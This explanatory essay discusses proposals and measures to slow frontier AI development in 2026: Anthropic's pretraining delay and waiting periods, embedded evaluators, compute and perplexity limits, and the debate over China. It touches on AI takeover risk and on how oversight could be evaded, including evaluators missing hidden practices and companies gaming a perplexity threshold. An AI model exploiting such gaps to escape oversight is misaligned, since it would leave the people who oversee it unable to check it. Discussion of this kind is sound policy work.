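Anthropic committed to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei warns that parts of the second are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A slowdown by Anthropic alone would leave out all its competitors, an agreement among democratic countries would leave out Chinese developers, and one that included China would still leave out covert projects.

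The evaluators are there because a company might hide its own acceleration. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The access lets them see far more than any outsider could a year earlier. But evaluators can examine only what they know about, and if OpenAI's own staff could overlook a message board for months, the six evaluators could miss one too.

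The heads of three competitors, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had all publicly agreed by that night, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days earlier. Parekh describes the companies as offering to slow themselves and asking the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone. This made it easy to agree, because a company that supports a limit on everybody doesn't have to slow down until somebody imposes one.

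In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition produces a race to the bottom, but asked why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to go public. A limit that held every company at its current position would have favored Anthropic, so rivals had some reason to doubt its motives even if its concern was sincere.

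### The summit, the hotline and the White House

Later in September, Donald Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Before the visit, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to use their planned AI dialogue to discuss a slowdown. It suggested starting with shared research and a way to define urgent safety concerns.

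In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the White House's more modest steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help if an accident in one country began to spread to another, or if one side was about to mistake an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what anyone may build. It also works only if the owner of a dangerous project is willing to use it, and a government that reported an accident in a covert project would be admitting that the project existed.

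The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerned American companies. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. In November he was still asking for a law, which suggests he didn't think the accord would be enough.

Trump rejected calls for a pause on the grounds that restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Amodei's second step therefore lacked the government support it needed, at least for limits on the pace of development. A company that wanted to slow down could do so alone or try to change the government's position.

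### Anthropic's training delay

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He also announced that Anthropic had already begun to slow down.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage in which Amodei says the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more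 than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay could reduce Anthropic's lead over China by 12% to 23%. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews (杨, 2026, *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*), the company was also moving more than 100 employees from core research and development to safety, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

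The table compares the measures that companies and governments adopted.

| Measure | What it limits | How anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Some of OpenAI's training and, in September, evaluation | Mainly through OpenAI's own account |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's ability to hide unsafe practices | The evaluators publish reports, with some redactions |
| US–China hotline | Nothing that either country builds | It imposes no limit to check |
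| Anthropic's training delay | One pretraining run, for at least six weeks | Evaluators inside the company could confirm it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Evaluators could examine records of the model's use |

These limits do not apply to Chinese developers or stop an American competitor from training a stronger model while Anthropic waits.

### Why six weeks may amount to three days

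The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*, models how AI progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. The group used this model to estimate how long Anthropic's measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone them by two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

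The estimate is so small because it assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. During those six weeks, staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods, which the postponed run can then use. Dangerous capabilities therefore arrive later by only 5% to 7% of the delay. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, the effect would presumably have been much larger.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of letting companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable.

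| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
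| 15% limit on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't confirm one another. The group says its estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are highly uncertain. It also assumes, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

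Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods don't achieve more because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that only six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then delay that level by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

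The criticism is fair if the purpose was to postpone dangerous AI. But Anthropic said it delayed training to improve security and alignment, and better security could matter a good deal to a partial pause, because six weeks spent preventing theft of the weights might protect months of research time.

Transferring staff may also help safety research more than the delay does. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people at Anthropic already worked on safety. Two or three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive would give them between one and two person-years of additional work, whereas transferring a hundred more people to safety would add a hundred person-years every year. Interpretability can therefore gain from the transfer even if nobody else stops, although each researcher moved away from capabilities might reduce the company's lead.

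### Limits that would cover every company

Larsen and Dean's proposal would require AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor to check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. After the limit takes effect, it shifts most of the capabilities share to serving customers and safety research. The disclosures would give officials the figures they now lack to catch a company that secretly accelerates on ordinary chips. Larsen and Dean expect even a one-year delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

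Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit tied more closely to interpretability. Developers would promise not to train models beyond common thresholds until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen; lower scores are better. A model that typically gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

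Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good but not the best option. Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

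The proposal would give interpretability researchers a clear job, since their results would decide when development could resume. It would also put pressure on them, because companies would want to declare the milestone reached if a Chinese developer or a covert project was catching up. A model that passed a weak test might give those companies an excuse. Pachocki's limit works best if people who gain nothing from an early restart choose the test and judge the results.

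### The argument over China

Trump objects that an American slowdown helps China. Amodei partly agrees. In the second essay he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Even some of his critics agree that the United States can't simply stop, including Bauschard (2026), who criticizes the rest of Amodei's case in *The Race to What?*

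Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities matter, how large a lead would be dangerous, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control its own AI. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of stirring up an AI cold war while denying it.

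Other writers accept that the race matters but doubt that the United States would lose it by slowing down. *America First* argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, so the United States might be able to slow down without waiting for a global agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse methods to steal. If China's progress comes mostly from copying, fear of China is a poor reason to refuse even a slowdown of a few months.

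An indefinite American pause would not be safe under either argument, because Chinese companies would still have their own researchers. The two sides disagree mostly about how long the United States could safely wait.

A third group would try to include China. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, coordination must extend beyond democratic allies. It calls for a United Nations process on verification and for methods, drawn from arms control, that can work between rivals who distrust each other. Much of the inspection equipment for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

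Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would keep developing AI while governments talk. Lifland's plan would use up some of the American lead on an offer that China might refuse. But China is unlikely to believe an American government that asks it to stop while American companies continue at full speed.

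### A pause only if China joins

On 6 December, Amodei said that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that he thought such a pause very unlikely, especially a long one, but said that "we should try".

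A week earlier he had called pausing undesirable. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a pause that really included China would remove the danger that an authoritarian state builds powerful AI first. His other objection, that people would have to wait for AI's benefits, would remain, but he apparently accepts that delay if everybody pauses.

Amodei thought a "global slowdown" was more realistic. Democracies would regulate how fast their own companies develop AI. Chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation would slow China enough for democracies to do this without falling behind. China would also slow itself somewhat, because its leaders see AI as a political threat, and the two sides would negotiate a few measures, such as hotlines and bans on the most horrific military uses. Most of this doesn't require China's consent, which makes it easier to start,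 but Beijing could easily see it as an attempt to hold China back.

China's foreign ministry responded on 8 December. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for a global governance framework based on broad consensus and for prompt measures to prevent AI from getting out of control, The News International reported. The ministry wanted "genuine multilateralism". Mao neither accepted nor rejected a pause in these remarks, and didn't say what inspections China would allow. The reply could reflect real interest in an agreement, a wish to sound responsible while Chinese companies catch up, or both.

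Some Chinese observers had been suspicious since the summer. In June, Anthropic published a report warning that AI systems might be able to improve themselves within two years, and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares only days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. In the United States, Karpf raised the same conflict of interest. The headline of the DoNews report, which translates roughly as "unless the whole world pauses AI development together, we won't stop either", shows how the December statement could come across in China. Yang's article also mentions Britain's plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on AI safety, which Amodei supports. A proposal from a government without a leading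 AI company might arouse less suspicion than one from Anthropic.

No company or country had agreed to a shared limit, so a competitor that kept training while Anthropic waited broke no promise. The episode is therefore evidence about how hard it is to start a pause, but not about how many developers would cheat on one. It also can't be used to estimate the chance of detecting a covert project, since no inspectors were looking for one.

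The attempted slowdown doesn't settle whether the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which developers would gladly stop if everyone else did, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would race anyway. Developers would say they can't stop alone in both cases, since those that intend to race can use their rivals as an excuse. Governments could learn more by offering specific limits and inspections that also applied to their own companies, and seeing who refused. Even a government that accepted might have signed in order to cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.
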